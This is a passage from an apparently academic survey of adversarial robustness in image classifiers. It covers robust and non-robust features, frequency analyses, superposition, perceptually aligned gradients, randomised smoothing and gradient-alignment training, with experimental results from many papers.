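Attacks that also move the predictions of separately trained networks account for almost all of the robustness gap between the network trained on the robust dataset and the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues used their ensemble measure to test whether the robust dataset removes brittle features but leaves the network open to adversarial bugs. At 8/255, attacks fooled that network on 98% of test images, but the measure classed only 9.6% of those successes as bugs. Bugs therefore affected about 9% of all test images, compared with about 14% for the adversarially trained network. Other successful attacks affected about 89% of images for the network trained on the robust dataset and 24% for the adversarially trained one.

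The researchers then repeated the rebuilding procedure using the activations of the network trained on the robust dataset. If that network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like their target classes. Instead they mostly resembled their starting pictures, as the control images did. The network had apparently still learned non-robust features, even though its training images were meant to exclude them. This comparison relies on looking at sample images. Training another network on the new images and attacking it would give a more precise test.

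Crawford and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that robust features can contain useful brittle ones. A small example shows how the brittle features could survive the rebuilding. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $s$ and $t$. The label $y$ equals $s$ in 95% of cases and $-s$ in the rest, while $t$ is always $0.1y$. An attacker can change each number by 0.2, which is enough to reverse the sign of $t$ but not of $s$.

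A robust network might have the last-layer activations $s+t$ and $s-t$. Both are robust features, because an attacker can shift either by at most 0.4 and their values are usually about 1. The network adds them to get $2s$, so $t$ cancels and its predictions are robust. But an image can match both activations only if it has the same $s$ and $t$ as the target, so the rebuilt images also contain $t$. A new network trained for accuracy will rely on $t$, because $t$ always predicts the label correctly, and an attacker can reverse that network's predictions.

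### Optimising a dataset for robustness

In *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) optimised the images directly for the robustness of the network trained on them. Their algorithm repeatedly updates a network on the current images, attacks that network on the original images, and changes the current images so that training on them would lower the loss under attack. Ordinary training on the finished CIFAR-10 dataset gave 59.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, which is small. This is better than the 48.20% from 2019, but adversarial training had reached 82.48% against PGD. They also prove that, in the model with one strong feature and many weak ones, ordinary training on data optimised this way gives a robust linear classifier.

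Tsilivis and colleagues also optimised a dataset, using a formula for the behaviour of an infinitely wide network instead of a real network. A small convolutional network trained on their images had 67.0% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255, compared with 31.5% when it was adversarially trained. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to zero for the network trained on their images and to 26.2% for the adversarially trained one.

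More recent work also tries to compress the dataset, which makes the task harder. In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) construct images on which a few ordinary training steps change a network's weights much as adversarial training on the full dataset would. With 50 images per class, their CIFAR-10 networks had 62.9% ordinary accuracy and 10.7% robust accuracy against PGD at 4/255, while earlier compression methods had 2% to 4% robust accuracy. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report robust accuracy 2.8% higher on average than earlier robust methods, and warn that results depend heavily on the attack and the evaluation.

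Robustness also depends on which network is trained on the data. When Lai and colleagues trained different architectures on the same ten images, one per class, robust accuracy was 14.3% for the small convolutional network they had used to make the images, 7.1% for a ResNet-18 and 5.2% for a VGG11.

### Data and learner as joint causes

In the introduction to their 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues write that vulnerability is "also a property of the dataset", and in an appendix that it is "mainly" one. The weaker claim holds up. Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from almost zero to about 20% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, even under AutoAttack, and to 42.2% against PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 3/255. The controls rule out the process of rebuilding the images as the reason for these gains.

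The evidence doesn't support the claim that robustness comes mainly from the data. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, changing the training method on the original images raised robust accuracy from zero to 70.90%, over three times the gain from changing the images. With the images held fixed, augmentation alone more than doubled robust accuracy. The robust dataset's robustness also came from a training method, since building the dataset required an adversarially trained network.

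An image dataset usually contains several patterns that predict the labels, and the architecture, augmentation and loss all influence which of them a network learns. Crawford and colleagues argue that a dataset does not uniquely determine its features, because they depend on how a network processes the input. The failure at 8/255 is therefore compatible with networks relying on useful, brittle patterns, but it counts against the assumption that matching a robust network's activations removes those patterns from the images.

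## What non-robust features consist of

Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples can classify real photographs, so the perturbations must contain predictive patterns. That result doesn't show what the patterns are, and the perturbations look like noise to people. Researchers have proposed that the patterns are fine detail, small parts of recognisable objects, shortcuts that help only with labelling, or side effects of how networks store information. These proposals can overlap, since the first concerns where a pattern lies in the image and the last concerns what happens to it inside the network.

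### Fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shift from a bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With a high-pass filter, a network reached 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes, although people could hardly see anything in the images until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. With a severe low-pass filter, the images were blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%.

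Unaltered photographs therefore contain predictive detail that people don't notice. Yin and colleagues think this detail is probably related to the features in the mislabelling experiments. But a network trained only on filtered images has to use whatever they contain, so its accuracy doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs relies on the same detail.

Filtering only the test images gives more direct evidence. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a standard CIFAR-10 network scored 18.6% on severely low-pass-filtered images, so it depended on fine detail. A network for ImageNet-sized images lost only about 7% under its own low-pass filter, but the figures are hard to compare because the two filters differ in strength.

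Adversarial training makes CIFAR-10 networks less dependent on high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on blurred images from 72.7% to 82.1%. On images with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 72.6%.

Non-robust features include more than high-frequency patterns. Blurring or JPEG compression would remove such patterns, but defences based on this idea failed. Perturbations made for a standard network have more high-frequency content than photographs do, but they also contain low frequencies. Yin and colleagues expect an attacker who searches only the low frequencies to find errors easily.

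The vulnerable frequencies also depend on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks concentrated on high frequencies, while attacks on ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks concentrated on low and middle ones. These datasets also differ in where networks find useful information. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that attacks adapt to whichever frequencies a network is sensitive to, though it finds CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to low frequencies as well as high ones.

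Robust and standard models are vulnerable at different frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) describes swapping frequency bands between ordinary and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial images misled standard models most, while the low and middle frequencies misled robust models most.

Some of the grainy look of perturbations comes from the attack itself. The $L_\infty$ version of PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Maiya and colleagues note that this turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, since a gradient that fades smoothly from slightly positive to slightly negative becomes a hard edge.

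A perturbation budget limits the size of a change but not its frequency. For example, raising every blue value in a picture by 8/255 stays within the usual CIFAR-10 budget and alters only the lowest frequency, but it could mislead a network that relied on faint differences in average colour. Frequency therefore describes where a dataset's brittle patterns tend to lie, but it doesn't explain what they are or why they predict the label.

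### Small parts of recognisable patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argue that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These pieces look meaningless on their own. A perturbation too small to erase the whole dog can still erase or imitate the texture of its nose. The alternative view is that non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to the visible object.

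To test this, the researchers combined two of the MIT group's constructions. They trained networks on random-target and fixed-target datasets, so that the networks would learn mostly non-robust features. They then tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's activations, which were meant to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. The fixed-target network should do worse than chance, because its training data paired robust features with the wrong labels.

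In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the $L_2$ budget that the robust network was trained to resist. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet with nine animal classes and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training set | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, $\varepsilon$ = 1/16 | Rebuilt, $\varepsilon$ = 1/4 | Rebuilt, $\varepsilon$ = 1/2 | Rebuilt, $\varepsilon$ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random-target | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
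| CIFAR-10, fixed-target | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random-target | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed-target | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Leakage of robust features could explain some of the random-target results, so the fixed-target rows matter more. Accuracy in those rows is only one to four points above chance on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-9 it is about twice the 11% that guessing would give if the classes were equally common.

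The rebuilt images also still contain brittle patterns, since networks trained on them remain easy to attack with larger perturbations. These patterns could account for the scores even if whiskers and noses contribute nothing. But if they survive the rebuilding because robust features contain them, that is a form of entanglement. The test supports some link between brittle and robust patterns, but it doesn't identify any recognisable piece that a network uses.

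In a second experiment, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of images rebuilt from another standard network's activations, 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's activations ($\varepsilon = 1/16$), and 56.3% of those rebuilt from a much more robust network's activations ($\varepsilon = 1$). Targeted attacks made for slightly robust networks also fooled standard networks far more often than attacks made for standard ones. These results also suggest that standard networks do not rely mainly on artefacts that robust networks ignore.

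### Shortcuts of supervised learning

A pattern can predict labels without being much use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang, Guo and Wang compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

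The researchers made a non-robust dataset by changing pictures, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, so that a standard classifier's activations resembled those for a different picture. They trained separate networks on these images with supervised learning and with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning; masked-image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations.

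For a set of features $g$ and a training method $T$, the relative usefulness is

$$\mathrm{RU}(g,T) = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on } g}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On TinyImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.141 under diffusion.

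These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the features are unreal. The visible content matched the label in the robust images but was unrelated to it in the altered images. Supervised training rewards a network for finding the perturbation, but training a network to fill in patches or remove noise does little to make it represent the perturbation. If a centred image has length 14, a perturbation of length 0.5 accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared pixel values the network has to reproduce.

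That can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained without labels do pick up some perturbations. The researchers also made non-robust datasets by attacking the three kinds of unsupervised network, starting from random noise. Training on these datasets gave the following CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Network attacked | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
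| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In each row, the highest accuracy comes from the method used to train the attacked network. Contrastive learning still reached 41.80% when the perturbations were on photographs instead of noise. So each training objective, including supervised learning, seems to have its own brittle features.

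The separation isn't complete, though. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classifier lowered it to 0.78%. A simplified contrastive attack, which only pushed an image's representation away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

A feature that fails these tests can still be real in the sense that it predicts labels. Non-robust features help classify unaltered photographs, whereas a backdoor affects only pictures carrying a mark that an experimenter inserted. The experiments show that the training objective strongly affects which of a dataset's predictive patterns a network learns.

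### Interference between stored features

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, offers a different kind of answer. Here the brittleness comes from how the network stores a pattern, and the pattern itself may be perfectly recognisable. Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and an image activates it with strength $a_i$. The layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a later layer that looks for feature $j$ reads

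$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but that is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose the direction for "feathers" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 100 unrelated features, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. A photograph of a car has no feathers but activates two of the unrelated features with a strength of 1. These add at most 0.2 to the "feathers" reading, so the network ignores it. Suppose an attacker can then raise every feature by 0.05. Raising "feathers" directly adds only 0.05, but raising the other 100 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. This puts the reading well above 0.3, although the picture contains almost nothing like a feather. The perturbation would look like noise because it consists of small amounts of 100 unrelated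 features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, tests whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using toy networks that compress 100 input numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than the network has dimensions, which is possible when inputs are usually zero because the features then rarely interfere. As the researchers made zeros more common, the networks stored more features per dimension and generally became more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced both effects.

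Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations using a few directions from a large dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of standard ones. In the network's last stage, PGD examples activated about 351 directions on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images. Both results fit the superposition account, but the researchers couldn't change superposition in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from interference.

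Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best $L_2$ perturbation for their small networks from the overlaps between classes. PGD's perturbations pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Some agreement is expected, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows comes from the same weights as the calculation.

Stevinson and colleagues' vision-transformer results are a better test. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps between class directions predicted. In a network without a deliberate bottleneck, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but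 not that vulnerability requires it.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap between them.

Elimadi used the same toy set-up, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To know in advance which features were non-robust, he multiplied 30 of them by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 scaled-down features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

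The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition in this way, but the design makes the result likely. When each feature is zero 90% of the time, about three strong features are active at once, each with a value near 5.7. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the budget was several times what the attacker needed to create or erase one. The network also gains very little by keeping the faint features, because the same proportional error adds only 1/900 as much to the loss in a faint feature as in a strong one.

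The toy task has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint rather than predictive of a class but easy to reverse. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than standard training. He acknowledges the limits of a toy model and suggests repeating the test on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

### Whether interference is a bug or a feature

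Interference is arguably a bug because it contains no information about the correct class. In the feathers example, a network with enough dimensions could keep every feature without the weakness. But superposition is also useful because it lets a small network represent more features, and this would explain why adversarial examples are so common.

Sceptics reply that the toy experiments do not separate the effect of overlap between features from the effect of their number. A network that stores more features gives an attacker more to exploit, so vulnerability might rise with the number of features even if overlap were not the cause. The experiments with adversarial training hold the data fixed, which helps, but adversarial training may change more than the overlap.

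Another objection to the superposition account comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers force more features to overlap, the opposite should be true. Defenders answer that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features could have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. Sceptics respond that a thin layer still has to carry more information per neuron. Neither side can settle this without a way to measure superposition in these networks.

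The measure used in the toy models, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, is also disputed. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure without changing any prediction. The toy models avoid this problem because they use the same weights to compress the input and to reconstruct it, so rescaling them changes the output.

The mislabelling experiments are harder for the superposition account to explain. If a perturbation towards "frog" consists of unrelated features that happen to overlap with "frog", it is not obvious why training on it would help a new network recognise real frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this. This explanation could work if the new network stored its features in a similar arrangement. The unrelated features would then push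 its activations in the same direction as a real frog does, and the network would learn to associate that direction with the label "frog". Running the mislabelling experiment on toy networks whose feature arrangements are known could test this.

Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an example that doesn't directly use non-robust features, but this doesn't settle the matter. An interference attack adds small amounts of real features that don't belong to the target class.

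Interference can meet the formal definition of a feature and still be a bug in practice, because a network with more capacity could avoid it without losing anything useful. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same pattern could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

### Unaltered images that brittle features get wrong

A feature that predicts the label on average will still point to the wrong class in some pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, a study from October, looked for such cases among the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist $L_2$ perturbations of up to 1:

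| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model right | 66.14% | 10.00% |
| Standard model wrong | 4.28% | 19.57% |

The researchers focus on the 2,140 images (4.28%) that only the robust model classified correctly. They argue that brittle patterns in these images mislead the standard model. When they removed the high frequencies, the standard model classified 31.8% of these images correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both models had classified correctly.

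Part of this recovery may be a selection effect. The standard model gets none of the 2,140 images right, so any change to them can only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges had a similar effect. In a run that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 left the group after the crop, while 873 others joined it. Many of these images may lie close to the standard model's decision boundary, where almost any small change can change its answer.

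Zhang and colleagues also transferred the high frequencies of misclassified images to other pictures that both models had classified correctly. The altered pictures received the source image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from choosing among 1,000 classes at random. They conclude that the high frequencies mislead only in combination with the image they came from. However, the altered pictures kept their own low frequencies, which were usually enough for a correct classification, so the transferred high frequencies had to outweigh strong evidence for the correct class.

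The affected images also vary from model to model. When two models had different architectures, the images affected in both usually made up less than 15% of those affected in either. This suggests that the errors depend on what each network learned, not on a fixed set of misleading photographs. Any two imperfect networks disagree on some images, so attributing the errors to non-robust features in particular would require knowing how often a second standard network corrects the first one's mistakes.

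The standard model is right on 10.00% of images that the robust model gets wrong, while the reverse is true of 4.28%. Even if brittle patterns cause all of the standard model's errors on that 4.28%, the standard model is still more accurate overall by 5.7 points (76.15% against 70.4%).

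## What the input gradients of robust models show

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradients of several networks as images. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges and outlines of the objects in the photographs.

### Gradient pictures

Many of the numbers in an input gradient are negative and most are tiny, so they need rescaling before a screen can show them. For colour photographs, Tsipras and colleagues cut off any number more than three standard deviations from the mean, then stretched the rest to fill the range from 0 to 1. With $\mu$ for the mean of the gradient's entries and $s$ for their standard deviation, an entry $g_i$ is in effect shown as

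$$\frac{\min(\max(g_i,\ \mu - 3s),\ \mu + 3s) - (\mu - 3s)}{6s}.$$

An average gradient entry appears as 0.5, the middle value, and an entry three or more standard deviations above average appears at full brightness. For the MNIST digits, the researchers coloured positive entries blue and negative ones red. They used no smoothing, which earlier methods had needed to produce anything recognisable from a standard network.

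The rescaling discards the gradient's overall size, so the picture would look the same if every entry were 100 times smaller. The pictures therefore show the pattern of a network's sensitivity but not its strength.

Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, including ten randomly chosen images from each dataset, and called the experiments "only exploratory". A later paper, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), measured one aspect of the effect by correlating the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges in the photograph. The correlation was about −0.45 for a standard network and about +0.56 for two robust ones.

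The standard network's gradient tends to be weaker where the edges are stronger, so it is not pure noise, which would have a correlation near zero. It still highlights the same object as the robust networks' gradients. Edges are also only part of what people recognise, and a simple edge detector would score very well on this measure without identifying what the photograph shows.

### Large perturbations

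A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. To see how following it further changes an image, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. They trained their robust CIFAR-10 network against $L_2$ perturbations of up to 0.314 and allowed the attack up to 4.7. For Restricted ImageNet, the budgets were 1 and 40. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, a perturbation of length 40 changes each colour value by about 26 steps out of 255, which is easy to see.

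Attacks on the robust networks often produced images that a person could mistake for examples of another class. With the same perturbation budget, attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original image. For the robust networks, blending the original and attacked images in varying proportions gave a plausible, gradual change from one class to the other.

With budgets this large, the robust network may be right to change its answer, since the picture has visibly changed. The result also helps to rule out a kind of false robustness in which a defence seems to work only because its gradients give the attack no useful direction. Here, following the gradients produced images recognisable as other classes.

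### Making images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. Their only trained network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had not been trained to generate images. They made a picture of class $y$ in the following steps.

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of the class, using the average and covariance of their pixel values.
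2. Draw a random start image $x_0$ from this distribution. It has roughly the colours of the class but no clear object.
3. Run targeted $L_2$ PGD from $x_0$. Each step makes the classifier more confident in $y$, and the image has to stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$.

The result is an approximate solution of

$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y).$$

The researchers used 60 steps of length 1 with a budget of 40 for ImageNet, and 60 steps of length 0.5 with a budget of 30 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 steps can't move an image further than 30 in total, so the number of steps limits the perturbation and the budget has no effect. A perturbation of length 30 is also very large for a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, it would change every colour value by more than half its range.

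The table compares the results with real images and with BigGAN and WGAN-GP, two networks trained to generate images. The Inception Score is high when a separate, standard classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set.

| Source of images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
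| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| One robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier's ImageNet images have a better Inception Score than BigGAN's but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), so the higher score does not show that they are more realistic. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because their images are in effect adversarial examples. These often transfer between models, so the classifier used to compute the Inception Score is likely to be overconfident about them. Although the robust classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, it had learned enough about the appearance of 1,000 classes to produce recognisable pictures of them.

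The same procedure, with small changes, can edit existing pictures. To fill in a missing square, the researchers lowered the loss for the correct class while penalising changes outside the square. Some results differed from the original but looked plausible, while others were clearly wrong. To sharpen a low-resolution photograph, they enlarged it and then made small, limited changes that raised the score for its class. On Restricted ImageNet this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for ordinary interpolation, or about 5% less squared error. They also turned rough sketches of animals into more realistic images.

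Following a robust model's input gradient can change an image recognisably without changing the right object. In one attempt to turn zebras into horses, raising the "horse" score of a classifier trained to resist $L_\infty$ perturbations did not produce horses. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so its gradient favoured changes to the background.

### Recovering images from activations

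One can also optimize an image to match the last-layer activations of a target photograph, rather than to raise a class score. The MIT group used this method to build the robust dataset. The resulting images resembled their targets only when the activations came from a robust network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) measured this difference.

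With $R(x)$ for the activations, $x_1$ for the starting picture and $x_2$ for the target, they found the best match within a distance $r$ of the start:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le r} \frac{\lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2}{\lVert R(x_2) \rVert_2}.$$

This value became small for the standard network with little change to the image, but it stayed large for the robust network until $r$ was far greater than the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training optimizes for stable predictions only within the small range of those perturbations, so its effect extended well beyond that range.

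The recovery also worked for photographs of classes the network had never seen and for patterned random images, so the activations must contain more information about an image's appearance than the training labels require. When Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to maximise a single activation, recognisable patterns appeared, and the same activation produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images.

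Later researchers trained separate networks to do the reconstruction. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) reports that reconstructions from a robust classifier could pass for the original photograph at a glance. Some of that realism probably comes from the reconstructing network, which has learned what photographs look like. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) finds that more robust networks are easier to decode and notes that this could be a security problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) considers recognisable gradients as a possible reason why robust models leak more private information.

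### Randomised smoothing

All of these robust networks had gone through adversarial training, so recognisable gradients might have been a side effect of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested a different route to robustness called randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to a picture many times, runs an ordinary network $f$ on each noisy copy, and averages the probabilities:

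$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[ f(x + \eta) \big].$$

A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the average much. This gives a guarantee that holds against every possible attack. If the most likely class has an average probability $p_1$ and the runner-up has $p_2$, the prediction stays the same for any $L_2$ perturbation shorter than

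$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2) \right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. In practice the average comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but never on adversarial examples. They ran 300 steps of targeted PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images showed recognisable features of the target class, as did images from an adversarially trained network but not those from a standard one. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered parts of the object across the image. Even the better images often lacked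 overall coherence. For example, one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

The images were only slightly less developed with one noisy copy per step instead of 20. This is some evidence against the explanation that averaging produces the result by cancelling the noise in an ordinary gradient, although some averaging still takes place over the whole attack if each of the 300 steps draws new noise. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network also made little visible difference, although it gives much better guaranteed accuracy. These comparisons, all made by eye, show that recognisable gradients don't depend on adversarial training, but not that every robust classifier has them.

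### Training for aligned gradients

If robust networks tend to have recognisable gradients, a network trained to have such gradients might turn out to be robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any adversarial examples. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big( 1 - \cos\big( \nabla_x f_\theta(x)_t,\; g(x,t) \big) \Big).$$

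The first term is the usual cross-entropy on unaltered training images. In the second, $f_\theta(x)_t$ is the score for class $t$, and $g(x,t)$ is a target gradient, the direction in which $x$ should change to look more like class $t$. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so the added term constrains the direction of the model's gradient but not its length. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment term.

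Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three have the form $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, which points from the image $x$ to a representative $r_t$ of the target class $t$. The representative was an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image of that class nearest to $x$. The fourth came from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

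To check that the training had worked, they ran large targeted attacks and looked for features of the target class. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 or an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, $L_2$ | ResNet-18, $L_\infty$ | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, $L_2$ | Transformer, $L_\infty$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
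| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Aligned to one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Aligned to nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% | 79.00% | 13.91% | 0.15% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
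| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

The choice of attack matters more than usual here because this method trains the same gradients that PGD follows. A network could meet the objective and still have gradients that steer an attack away from adversarial examples. AutoAttack doesn't rely on gradients alone, so the robustness is probably real.

For the ResNet-18, every kind of target gives substantial $L_2$ robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. The vision transformer gains much less from the three simple targets, and almost nothing under $L_\infty$ attacks. With diffusion targets it does better than with $L_2$ adversarial training on every measure, but adversarial training works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on so few images. The advantage over adversarial training is also large on STL, which has only 5,000 training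 images. There, the ResNet-18 reached 65.96% accuracy under $L_2$ attack, compared with 46.33% for its adversarially trained counterpart.

Raising $\lambda$ made the changes more recognisable and the model more robust. Ganz and colleagues also added the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% against the $L_\infty$ attacks used in training and from 57.41% to 62.66% against $L_2$ attacks, which the network had not trained on.

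### Whether the targets already carried robustness

The experiment would be circular if the target gradients came from a robust classifier. Researchers already knew that a network can inherit robustness by imitating a robust network's input gradients, and *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) builds on this finding. Ganz and colleagues therefore ruled out such targets, but a target can favour robustness even if no robust network produced it.

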